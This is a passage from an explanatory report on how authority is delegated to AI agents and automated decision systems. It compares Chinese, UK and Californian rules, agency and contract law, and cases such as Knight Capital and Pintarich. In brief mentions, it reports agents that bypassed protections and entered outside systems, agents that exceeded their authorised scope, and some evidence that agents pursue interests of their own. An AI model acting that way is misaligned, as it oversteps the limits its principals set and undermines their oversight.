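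- those reserved exclusively for the user;
- those that need the user's authorisation;
- those an agent may take autonomously.

Users must keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and to have the final say over it. The agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

Item 6 does not assign decisions to categories or specify who should. Geopolitechs asks, for instance, whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans. In case B, a developer might let the agent choose a brand of detergent autonomously, require authorisation for payments, and leave any decision to open a credit account to the household. Item 6 does not clearly rule out another developer letting the agent open a store account under a general authorisation to "pay however is cheapest".

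The final say is also less useful if it comes too late. If the agent sends a payment on Monday and the user finds out on Tuesday, she can only try to get the money back. To give users a real final say, developers would have to limit autonomous decisions to reversible ones or warn the user in time to intervene. Item 6 mentions neither option, though the document elsewhere calls for tools to detect, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour.

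In case C the user is the lender, so item 6 protects the lender from an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent that wrongly refuses an applicant while following those instructions still fully complies with item 6. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 protects the applicant better. If an automated decision has a major effect on her, she can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means.

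#### How much of the document is binding

Accounts of the Implementation Opinions differ on enforcement, mostly because of item 11. It says that in "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and other regulators will decide where companies may use agents and will apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, it relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

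Geopolitechs concludes that sensitive sectors "will face" these measures and expects finance to be one of those sectors. The text is more cautious, directing regulators to introduce the tiers "prudently" and to act in accordance with laws, regulations and standards. It does not name the sensitive sectors. It supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but does not list finance.

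The document also sets no penalties and no compliance deadline for companies. It mentions disciplinary action for abuses such as false advertising, but only within a voluntary scheme in which industry organisations rate companies' conduct. It is best understood as a joint policy setting out work for officials. A Chinese lender would have to file its agent with a regulator only if another rule required it, and a regulator could rely on item 11 to make such a rule.

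### How the ICO applies existing law

The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026. On its *Next steps* page, it describes the report as early-stage thinking and tells readers not to treat it as guidance. The report is still useful because data protection law already applies to anyone who uses an agent to process personal data in the course of business.

The ICO page's warning matters less for the chapter on risks, since much of that chapter restates that law. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says an organisation cannot blame its agent for errors, because an agent is not a legal entity. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The ICO also doubts that members of the public have the skills to maintain an agent's controls. In case B, this puts much of the responsibility on the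 company that runs the shopping service.

Open goals make it especially hard to apply purpose limitation, the rule that organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes. A goal such as "keep the house supplied" could seem to justify reading the family's calendar to see when guests are coming, or their messages to find out who is ill. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted argued that more context helps an agent perform better. The ICO replies that organisations should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful one day.

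An agent may also infer sensitive data that nobody gave it, such as a person's religion from regular orders of kosher food, or diabetes from orders of glucose test strips. The law has stricter conditions for using such data, and the ICO expects organisations to assess in advance whether their agent could infer it.

#### The call for evidence

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, with 45 questions and a deadline of 20 November, according to the National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). The ICO also used it to state some current expectations. Legal 500 reports that the amount of autonomy should be a deliberate design choice, and that the ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. One explanation at the start may not be enough if the agent's data sources and recipients change later.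 The ICO accepts that further notices and approvals would make agents less convenient.

Two of these expectations concern authority. A user's instruction to an agent does not provide a legal basis for all the data processing that follows. A company that sets an agent's permissions and access controls may count as a controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed and is legally responsible for that processing. A developer may therefore be responsible for what its agent does after a customer starts using it.

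This approach covers people whom item 6 of the Chinese document leaves out. The ICO blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens its user's contacts to send invitations. The user agreed to this, but her friends did not, and data protection law applies to their details too.

The ICO has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models. These enquiries do not mean the ICO has found a breach. Malcolm expects the ICO to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

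### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacements apply only to significant decisions. When the agent in case C refuses an applicant after thirty steps, the decision under these rules could be the refusal itself, an earlier step that settled the outcome, or all thirty steps together.

Looking only at the refusal is simplest, because the applicant knows when it happened and what she wants changed, but it would also make the rules easy to avoid. Suppose the agent collects the bank records, questions the applicant and writes half a page recommending refusal, which an underwriter reads and approves. If only the last step counts, a human made the decision. The underwriter may have thought about it carefully, but almost everything she knew about the applicant came from the agent.

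If the underwriter almost always follows the agent's recommendation, the recommendation probably counts as a decision under the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, as the credit score did in that case.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to earlier steps. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income. At step 4 the agent asks an applicant about her main job, which pays £2,000 a month, but not about other income. At step 19 it calculates that repayments of £900 would take 45% of her income, and at step 30 it refuses her. She also earns £500 a month from a second job, so if the agent had asked about other income, the figure would have been 36% and she would have passed.

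Step 4 determined the outcome, but choosing a question is not obviously a decision with significant effects. SCHUFA produced the same kind of score for every applicant, and lenders routinely relied on it, whereas step 4 may be different in the next application, and nobody could have known at the time that it would matter. Treating every potentially important step as a separate decision would also take a lot of time. If an underwriter spent two minutes reviewing each of the thirty steps, every application would take her an hour.

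In its call for evidence, the ICO tells organisations to consider the entire workflow when assessing whether the rules apply, and warns that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful, according to Legal 500. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) notes that the rules can also cover outcomes that result from both human and automated decisions. So an employee who checks the applicant's passport at step 7 does not turn the refusal into a human decision. Assessing the whole workflow addresses the CJEU's concern in SCHUFA about companies dividing up the work.

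The ICO's approach leaves it somewhat unclear where a workflow begins and ends. If a credit agency's agent estimates a loan applicant's income and passes the figure to the lender's agent, each company might claim that its own workflow contains no decision about a loan. After SCHUFA, the agency would struggle to argue this if its estimate largely determined the outcome.

A workflow can also contain more than one significant decision. At step 9 the agent might suspend the application for three weeks while it waits for a document, and the applicant might lose the flat she was about to buy. The delay would affect her significantly even if the agent later approved the loan.

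The most workable reading is probably that the refusal, or the suspension, is the decision the lender must tell the applicant about and that she can contest. The whole chain would then determine whether a human was meaningfully involved and what the lender must explain. That fits the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which requires a company to describe the procedure it actually applied. The lender would tell the applicant that it had assumed an income of £2,000, and she could point out the second job.

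The lender can do this only if it knows what the agent did. The ICO recommends keeping logs that allow an organisation to reconstruct events, and involving humans at the "critical moments" of the process. But at step 4 the agent failed to ask a question, and a log of the questions it did ask would not reveal the omission. To spot it, the lender also needs a list of questions that every applicant should get. Making that list compulsory would also make the agent more predictable, which would move case C back towards case A.

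For now, the whole-workflow approach is an expectation in a call for evidence, and a court could take a narrower view.

Household agents can make significant decisions as well. Suppose the adult in case B asks the agent to find a nanny, and it rejects nine of twelve candidates without showing them to her. Data protection law in the UK and the EU exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. That exemption may cover her, but it does not cover the company that provides the agent. If the ICO's broad view of controllers is right, the company might owe the nine candidates an explanation, even though it does not know of them and did not choose the criteria.

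### Joint work by regulators, and rules on money

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to Malcolm, the forum has written to ministers urging organisations to engage early with regulators and show that they meet their legal obligations before launching agents. The letter does not create a licensing system, and a company does not break any rule merely by launching without consulting regulators. However, the ICO has warned that it will act against firms that rush to market without considering privacy risks.

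Some firms do need permission for what their agents do with money. In the UK, a firm that introduces consumers to lenders generally needs the FCA's authorisation as a credit broker, and a firm that initiates payments from customers' accounts at other banks comes under the rules on payment services. These requirements depend on the service, so a firm cannot avoid them by using an agent. The company behind the household's agent may not need permission as a credit broker while the agent only pays by card, but that could change if the agent starts to arrange loans for larger purchases.

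Malcolm reports that in November 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution, co-sponsored by the ICO, on privacy-protective agentic AI. The assembly's resolutions do not bind companies, but they may influence how authorities interpret their own laws, which matters to any company that sells the same agent in several countries.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents. It has focused mainly on security, ways for agents to identify themselves, and making different companies' agents work together. Such standards would help a shop establish whose agent is placing an order, but would be less useful to someone who wants to know why an agent turned her down. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but laws and contracts can make them compulsory.

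### How the documents compare

| | Singapore's framework | China's Implementation Opinions | The ICO's work on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the tools and data that the task needs | What the user has authorised; regulators decide on uses in sensitive sectors | A set purpose and set permissions for each agent |
| Authority | No wider than that of the person who authorises the agent | Three kinds of decision, with the final say for the user | A user's instruction does not make all data processing lawful |
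| Reversibility | A risk factor; human approval before irreversible actions | Tools to block and recover from non-compliant behaviour; product recalls | A right to contest significant automated decisions |
| Answerability | The deployer and the people who oversee the agent | Platform rules and user agreements define each side's responsibilities | The controller, which may include the developer |
| Binding? | No | Mainly a policy for officials; companies' duties come from other rules | No, but the law it interprets is |
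| Whom it protects | The deployer and its users, and others if the deployer considers them | Mainly users | Users and other people whose data the agent processes |

These documents offer little help to the shops in case B. Data protection law protects individuals, so it does not help a company that loses money. If the household's agent misreads a recipe, orders forty kilos of fresh fish and cancels the next morning, the fishmonger has to rely on contract law, and the household may argue that it never authorised the order.

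## Which decisions may be delegated, and within what limits

The agent that bought forty kilos of fish had permission to order food, but nobody had told it how much it could buy. A quantity limit would have prevented the contract dispute between the household and the fishmonger. The scope of a delegation must include such limits. Some decisions arguably should not be delegated to machines, however tight the limits.

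### The five parts of scope

A full description of scope covers purpose, type of decision, resources, number of cases and duration. The lender in case A and the household in case B might fill in the five parts like this:

| Part | Case A: the lender's model | Case B: the household's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess whether applicants for personal loans will repay | Buy food and cleaning products for the household |
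| Type of decision | Approve or refuse | Compare, order and pay, but never borrow |
| Resources | The application form and the credit file | One payment card, up to £100 a purchase |
| Number of cases | Every application | Ten orders a week |
| Duration | Until the next yearly check of the model | Until 31 December |

An action is within scope only if it satisfies all five. If the agent spends £40 on a birthday present in November, it respects the card limit and the end date but not the purpose.

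The lender's engineers set much of the model's scope when they build it. If the model reads fourteen fields from a form and returns a number, it cannot phone the applicant's employer or offer her a smaller loan. A list of its inputs and outputs shows what it can do. But its inputs and outputs don't limit how many applicants it scores, how long it stays in use, or what the scores are used for. Another department could use the same scores to screen job applicants without changing any code.

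Nobody could write such a list for the agent, because with a web browser and a payment card it can combine a few tools into too many courses of action. The household can only state a goal and set limits, and the goal alone rules out little. Inside Privacy points out that it is also harder to determine what personal data an agent needs when nobody is sure what it will do. Burges Salmon, a law firm, therefore advises organisations to set specific, limited purposes for each agent they deploy. An agent told to "buy food and cleaning products" has much less reason to read the family's calendar than one told to "keep the house supplied".

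### Decisions that should stay with people

China's policy on agents reserves some decisions for the user but does not list them. People who oppose delegating a decision to a machine usually cite dignity, discretion, severity or a lack of legal power. The strength of each reason depends on whether the decision concerns dismissal from work, welfare benefits or credit.

The argument from dignity is that people should not lose something important unless another person has considered their situation and is prepared to defend the decision to them. It is most convincing for dismissal, which usually involves judging someone's conduct and ends a relationship with people she knows. Even then, a manager who signs a letter drafted by software does very little to meet this requirement. The argument is weaker for loans, because applicants rarely expect to meet anyone, and some would rather type their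 debts into a form than explain them to a stranger. It is less clear how well the argument applies to benefits. A disabled claimant may find it degrading to have software award points for how far she can walk, but she may feel the same when an interviewer does it.

Discretion matters when the decision-maker has to weigh circumstances that no rule lists in advance. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets a public authority fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or margin of judgement. A state pension that depends on age and contributions could pass this test, but a hardship payment probably could not. Dismissal for misconduct also calls for discretion, because an employee who arrived late eleven times while her mother was in hospital is in a different position from one who overslept. But a lender is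 generally free to apply one rule to everybody, so the need for discretion is a weak reason to keep credit decisions with people.

A lack of legal power is mainly a problem for public bodies. A benefits agency can decide claims only as legislation allows, whereas employers and lenders mostly rely on their freedom of contract. The law can also limit delegation in licensed professions. California's AB 1979 prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. These legal limits apply however well the software performs, but a legislature can remove them by changing the law.

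Severity applies to all three decisions, since any of them can leave someone unable to pay the rent. But severity alone is a reason to give the decision to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, which could be the software. It also applies mostly to unfavourable outcomes, so a lender could let its model approve loans and send every refusal to an underwriter. If the lender received 200,000 applications a week and the model rejected 30%, underwriters would have 60,000 files to read each week. At ten minutes per file, that would take 10,000 hours, or 250 people working full time.

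The case for requiring a human decision-maker is therefore strongest for dismissal. For benefits, it depends on how much judgement the particular benefit requires, and for credit it depends almost entirely on how severe a refusal is.

### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, justified it by saying that AI systems are prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments". This argument about accuracy would weaken if the systems improved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) also considers severity, warning that relying on such systems for "life-impacting decisions" without proper oversight can be hazardous.

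Under the act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. It may rely "primarily" on one if it directs a human to corroborate the decision. That person need not be a manager, and may use either other evidence or the same data that the system used. This is less than either ITPro or PYMNTS suggests. ITPro summarises the act as meaning that a human has to make the decision to fire someone, and PYMNTS reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

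Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing an employee who has scanned 29% fewer parcels than her target for three weeks. A personnel officer checks the figure against the scanning records, finds it correct and confirms the dismissal. If the employee's scanner had been failing to register parcels, the records would not show it. The officer would have to talk to the employee or her supervisor to find out, which the act permits but does not require.

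The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in a separate written notice and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over it. An employer might claim that the score was only one of several factors, but would have to prove this once someone had shown that the employer used a system to make the decision. The clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but omits dismissal, apparently because the drafters did not fully remove gig workers, whose apps "deactivate" them, from the bill.

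SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Newsom objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on customer ratings that might have stopped companies from using automated tools to reward good workers (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). An earlier draft of SB 947 would have let workers sue for damages (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). In the final text, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

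California has banned dismissal with no human involvement, but it sets a fairly low minimum for what the human must do, so it reserves dismissal to humans only in a weak sense. The act is stricter about the purposes for which a system may be used. Even with human review, an employer may not use a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as her religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

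### How organisations set limits

For decisions that a machine may take, the delegator has to turn the five parts of scope into limits that work in practice. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise companies on AI, recommend supporting written instructions with technical controls. An agent told "Please don't spend more than £100" may misread the instruction or lose track of it, but the limit still holds if the card issuer declines anything above £100.

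A list of permitted actions limits the types of decision an agent may make. It is generally safer than a list of prohibited actions, because anything its author forgot stays off limits. For example, letting a household shopping agent buy only groceries and cleaning products rules out gift cards, which a ban on alcohol and electronics would accidentally allow.

Spending ceilings limit resources and are the easiest limits to enforce, since software can compare the amount spent with the ceiling. *The Emergence of Agentic AI*, from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, recommends clear spending limits for companies that try out agents on routine work. The lender in case C could similarly limit the size of the loans its agent may approve without an underwriter.

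Purpose limits are harder to enforce because payment records don't show why someone bought something. The company running the shopping service would have to use a substitute, such as the category of shop. An agent allowed to buy only groceries could then still buy a television at a supermarket.

If a delegation has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to renew it; otherwise it tends to continue because nobody thinks about it. The household might end the agent's permission on 31 December, and the lender might withdraw its model after a year unless its staff have compared the predictions with actual repayments. In a blog post on AI governance, Medeiros, Roosa and Tang advise organisations to ask about "scope creep", the gradual spread of a system into uses nobody approved, and to monitor how people use the system over time.

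### Why limits on single acts need a total

Suppose the household sets a limit of £100 per purchase and no other limit. A fault makes the agent treat each completed order as failed and try again once a minute. After an hour, it has made 60 purchases of £100, all within the limit, and spent £6,000.

The most the household can lose before someone notices is

*limit per purchase × purchases per hour × hours until someone notices.*

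The household chose only the first of these numbers. If the fault starts at midnight and someone checks the account at eight in the morning, the loss is £48,000, or the card's limit if that is lower. A ceiling of £300 a day would stop the agent after the third purchase, however fast it buys. That would still allow £9,000 of spending over a 30-day month, so the household probably needs a monthly ceiling too.

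An agent's speed matters because it removes the pauses in which a person might notice something wrong. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, says that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes its actions harder for users to follow.

#### Knight Capital

Something very similar happened to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Its software was an ordinary order router with no AI, so the case shows that missing limits on totals can cause harm even when a system follows fixed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the events in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

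Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that still activated the old function on that server. When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled.

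In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight did have limits. One required each order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would not have prevented the repetition, since every copy of an order could meet the price limit. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but that limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Senior staff saw the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits or raise an alarm.

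A spending limit has to count everything the agent has committed to spend, including payments that haven't yet gone through. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits on their total positions, but these limits ignored outstanding orders. A household could make the same mistake by counting only completed payments. If a shop charges the card only when it dispatches the goods, the agent could place sixty orders before any of them counted towards the limit.

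The rule Knight broke already required brokers to control both single orders and the firm's total exposure. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Limits on totals are just as useful for automated decisions. Say a lender usually refuses 30 of every 100 applicants. Then a data supplier starts sending monthly income in the field for annual income, and the model refuses 85 of the next 100. Each refusal follows from the data the model received, so a check on individual cases might find nothing odd. The lender could suspend automatic refusals whenever they exceed 45 of the last 100 cases, which would seldom happen by chance.

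### Cases that nobody foresaw

Written limits will always leave gaps. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts, which cannot provide for every future event because the parties do not foresee them all and writing them all down would be too expensive. Adding a rule after each accident closes only some of the gaps. In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault, but the SEC criticised it for not considering whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

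With agents, the gap also includes the choices the system makes itself. Mondaq describes lawyers trying to draft contracts that account for the difference between what a system "was told to do and what it chose to do". In 2026, developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

Suppose the household's agent finds its usual dishwasher tablets out of stock. Another shop offers them for £8 a month with a minimum term of two years. The household never mentioned subscriptions, and £8 is far below its limit of £100 a purchase, but accepting would commit the household to £192. An agent that applied the limit literally would accept, but the limit exists to keep the household from owing large sums without knowing it, so an agent that considered this purpose would ask first.

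An agent should usually ask when an action is not clearly permitted, or when it is permitted but seems to defeat the purpose of the limits. The delegator also has to decide what happens while the agent waits for an answer, because waiting has effects too. For tablets, nothing needs to happen in the meantime. A benefits system that cannot interpret a document should normally continue the payments until an official has looked at it, since the claimant may have nothing else to live on. A lender's agent should keep the application open rather than refuse it because the agent is uncertain.

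The scoring model in case A cannot obtain more information about an unusual applicant. If a farmer's whole income arrives in September, the model will return a score based on eleven months without earnings, without flagging the case as unusual. The lender therefore has to build a separate check that identifies applicants unlike those in the model's training data and sends them to an underwriter. This check will also miss some cases, because somebody has to decide in advance which differences count.

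### Whether narrow limits make agents useless

A household saves little effort by delegating its shopping if it must approve every carton of milk, and companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Mondaq reports that many large corporate buyers now prohibit their suppliers from using AI agents at all. Such a ban covers even an agent that manages stock inside the supplier's own systems and never touches the buyer's data. To illustrate what companies might lose under these bans, Mondaq cites a large study in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve about 15% more issues per hour. The objection to blanket bans is fair, but the assistant worked alongside people, so the study is weak evidence of what a company gains by letting an agent act alone.

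The usual reply is that an agent's authority can start narrow and widen as it builds a track record. The household could approve every order in the first month, then allow purchases under £20 without approval, and later those under £100. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also recommend reducing an agent's authority if it exceeds its limits, with measures from restricting its permissions to taking it out of service.

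An error-free record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent completes 100 purchases without an error, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 purchases without an error. Both figures hold only if future purchases resemble past ones. Three hundred grocery orders are almost no evidence of how the agent would choose a boiler, and the record loses much of its value when the developer replaces the underlying model. It therefore makes sense to widen one part of the agent's scope at a time, for example by raising the spending limit while keeping the same list of products.

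Track records are harder to build for decisions about people. When a household's agent buys the wrong detergent, someone in the household notices. A lender finds out which of its borrowers fail to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its model could refuse thousands of good applicants and still have an excellent record. The lender could test this by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, though it would bear the losses on those loans.

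## Who may confer authority, and how it passes down a chain

Delegators can hand over only powers they hold themselves. A household can raise its agent's spending limit from £20 to £100 because the money belongs to the household, but it cannot let the agent spend a neighbour's money, however good the agent's record is. The same rule applies when an agent passes part of its work to another agent.

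### Access, permission and legal power

An agent needs technical access, such as a working password, to do anything. It also needs the delegator's permission, and someone must have the legal power to make the result valid. Each of these can exist without the other two.

Access, permission and legal power can each exist without the other two. If a lender tests an agent on its loan system and forgets to delete the agent's password, the agent still has access, but nobody has permitted it to approve loans or given it the power to commit the lender. A woman who tells her agent to sell her mother's car has given it permission, but the agent cannot log in to the mother's account, and the daughter has no legal power to sell the car. If a statute lets computers decide pension claims, the legal power exists even if the pensions office has neither approved its program for use nor connected it to its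 records.

A system with both access and permission may still lack legal authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme had welfare data and the government's backing, but the law did not allow it to calculate debts the way it did.

Bucci and Lu wrote *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft, for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. They warn that without proper controls, systems act to the limits of what they can do. A human assistant who finds a safe open, by contrast, usually knows that this doesn't give them permission to take what is inside.

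### Agency law and the forty kilos of fish

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American case law, sets out three ways in agency law to hold the household to its agent's order of forty kilos of fish.

An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. The household told its agent to buy food but never mentioned quantities. A human housekeeper could not reasonably have believed that the family wanted forty kilos of fish for one recipe, so the agent probably had no actual authority to buy that much.

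Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. If the household registered the agent with the fishmonger as its buyer and paid for the agent's earlier orders, the fishmonger has a good argument. The agent's own assurance that it may buy fish would not be enough. The size of the order also matters, since a fishmonger who normally sells this family one kilo a week might have been expected to call them before filling a much larger order.

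Ratification means approving an act afterwards. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. If the household keeps the fish for a party, it owes the full price for all forty kilos, because it cannot ratify the purchase of ten kilos and return the other thirty.

The dispute therefore depends less on how the agent read the recipe than on what the household had told the fishmonger.

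Agency law also normally bars an agent from appointing another agent to do its work, because the principal chose the first one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes two exceptions. The agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, based on something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when it cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. For example, a household that chose a shopping agent for its privacy policy has not clearly agreed to let a second company's agent see the household's address and card details.

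### Where the comparison with people fails

In agency law, both principal and agent must be able to hold rights and obligations. Software cannot hold either, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, still finds the comparison useful for identifying what can go wrong. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without specifying the platform, the products or the acceptable sales methods. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes has to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which would make them ask more often.

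Other duties of human agents are harder to apply to AI agents. A human agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the task, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". A human agent must also be loyal to the principal. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but profit-making companies build them, and those companies' interests may conflict with the principal's. For example, a shopping agent might use a family's confidential information to produce personalised advertising that benefits its developer.

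The comparison with human agents is weakest on remedies. A principal can pay a human agent a commission, check her work, or sue her. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with systems that work extremely fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A 10% commission won't change how a shopping agent behaves unless its developers train it to maximise commissions, which the household is unlikely to want.

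A sceptic could even argue that agency law is irrelevant because software holds no duties. An estate agent who secretly takes money from the buyer has wronged the seller and must give the seller the money, but on this view a shopping agent that favours shops which pay its developer has breached no duty.

The objection is right about the part of agency law that disciplines agents. Only a person or organisation can owe loyalty, so for a shopping agent the duty would have to fall on the company that runs it. But the rules on actual and apparent authority determine what the principal owes to outsiders. The household and the fishmonger both have legal capacity, and the law needs a rule for them whether or not the agent between them has it too. Courts would have to adjust the test for actual authority, perhaps by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed.

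### Contracts that software makes

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by treating software as a tool and attributing its acts to whoever uses it. The leading American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms.

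Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, an electronic agent's involvement in making a contract does not invalidate it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The act does not explain when an action is attributable, but under the official comments on the uniform act, the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. The uniform act's drafters had in mind programs that did only what their code prescribed. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

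On this approach, the household would probably have to pay for the fish. The uniform act does let people escape some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. This rule helps someone who types 40 instead of 4 on a website with no confirmation page. It fits case B badly because the household's own agent made the mistake and no individual typed anything.

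The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed surprises directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force until a state enacts it. Under this one, the parties can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an unexpected action, however, if two conditions hold:

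- the person to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

The household would easily meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the seller. A local fishmonger who gets an order for 40 kg to a second-floor flat ought to suspect a mistake, while a wholesaler that gets fifty such orders a day has no reason to. The rule shares the risk more evenly than one that always binds the user, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

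The question is harder still if the seller's software accepts the order a second later and no person sees it. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The majority asked what the programmer had known or believed when he wrote the program. He had not set out to exploit a mistake of this kind, so the exchange had no right to cancel. That test works for a program with fixed rules, like the one in this case, but the developer of a general-purpose shopping agent has probably never thought about the particular goods it orders.

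### Computers that decide for public bodies

Statutes usually give a public power to a particular office, but under the Carltona principle, British courts let responsible officials exercise a minister's powers. In 1943 a food company, Carltona, challenged an order requisitioning its factory. The Commissioners of Works held the power to make such orders, but an official had signed this one. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because ministers have too many functions to perform in person. The official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister remains answerable to Parliament for it.

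The principle has limits even for people. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally.

Carltona probably does not cover software. One argument that it does is that a minister can answer to Parliament for a program just as for a civil servant. But the court had in mind responsible officials who, unlike the scoring model in case A, could judge a case on the minister's behalf and refer it upwards if it was too important for them.

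Some legislatures have removed the doubt by authorising computers to make decisions. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make some decisions, which then count as the minister's. Under both acts an official remains responsible, but neither act requires that person to look at the individual case.

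The Australian case of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without a clear rule. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a template-letter system, which generated a letter stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, apparently including the interest. The officer did not see the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest.

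Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and nobody had decided to waive the interest, so the letter recorded no decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt as authorities increasingly made decisions without human mental processes.

The dissent is more convincing as a general rule. If a decision always needs a human mental process, an authority could disown any inconvenient automated letter, and a claimant might have nothing to appeal against when a program refuses her benefit. The majority had reason to be careful, since a typing error should not change a tax bill. But a private company that sent such a letter would struggle to argue that nobody had meant it, because the customer could rely on appearances. Courts are much more reluctant to let appearances enlarge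 a power that a statute limits.

### Passing authority down a chain

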